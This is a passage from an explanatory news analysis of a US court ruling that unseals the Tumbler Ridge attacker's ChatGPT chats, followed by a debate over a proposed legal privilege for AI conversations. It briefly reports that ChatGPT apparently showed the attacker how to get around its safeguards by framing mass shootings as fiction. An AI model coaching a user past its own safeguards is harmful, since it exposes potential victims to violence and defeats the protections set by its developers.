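The ruling of 3 December goes further by making the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats public under her name. OpenAI and Altman had asked the court to keep them sealed in the lawsuits over the shooting. American courts generally let the public see the evidence in a case, and anyone who wants to keep it secret must give specific, compelling reasons. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI and Altman had not done so.

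Much of the material was already public through news reports. OpenAI cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law to justify secrecy, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. The Canadian Press reports that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more that the question was pending.

Corley ordered the release for 8 December, without the conversations about making explosives or other weapons. The two sides have 14 days to meet and discuss which parts of those conversations should stay sealed. The plaintiffs had also asked the judge to black out possible sexual content involving a minor, but Corley refused because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

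The logs may help outsiders judge how specific the attacker's threats were. They may also help check a report in Mother Jones magazine that ChatGPT's replies showed her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction.

### Should chats with AI be privileged?

In June 2025, during the dispute over deleted chats, Altman proposed an "AI privilege" and compared talking to an AI with talking to a lawyer or doctor. A privilege is a legal rule that keeps certain confidential conversations out of court, even when they would be useful evidence.

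Existing law protects chats only in some circumstances. In 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude, because he had no reasonable expectation that they would stay confidential and no lawyer had told him to use Claude, according to the legal site JD Supra. But in June a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for someone's ChatGPT records because they were legal research for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

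The best argument for a broader privilege is that people may not ask a chatbot for help if they fear an employer or former spouse could obtain the chats in a lawsuit.

A privilege could also hide evidence from people in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A California judge ordered the company to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A strong privilege might have prevented that order. Because attorney-client privilege generally survives the client's death, a rule modeled on it could also have kept the Tumbler Ridge logs from the families of the people the attacker killed.

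OpenAI would benefit too, since chat logs are often the main evidence of what its product told someone. A chatbot also has no license, unlike lawyers and therapists, who can lose theirs for breaking their professional duties to the people who confide in them.

A legal privilege for chats would restrict their use as evidence in court, but by itself it wouldn't stop OpenAI from monitoring them. That monitoring also makes a privilege harder to justify, since the law usually protects only conversations that both sides keep confidential.

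A narrower privilege could meet most of these objections. It could cover only conversations in which people seek help with health or legal problems, and let the user, not OpenAI, decide whether to invoke it. It could also exclude conversations used to plan a crime, as attorney-client privilege does, and lawsuits about what the chatbot said. A former spouse then could not use what someone had confided to ChatGPT as evidence in a custody dispute, and OpenAI could not use the privilege to withhold ChatGPT's answers in a lawsuit about them.
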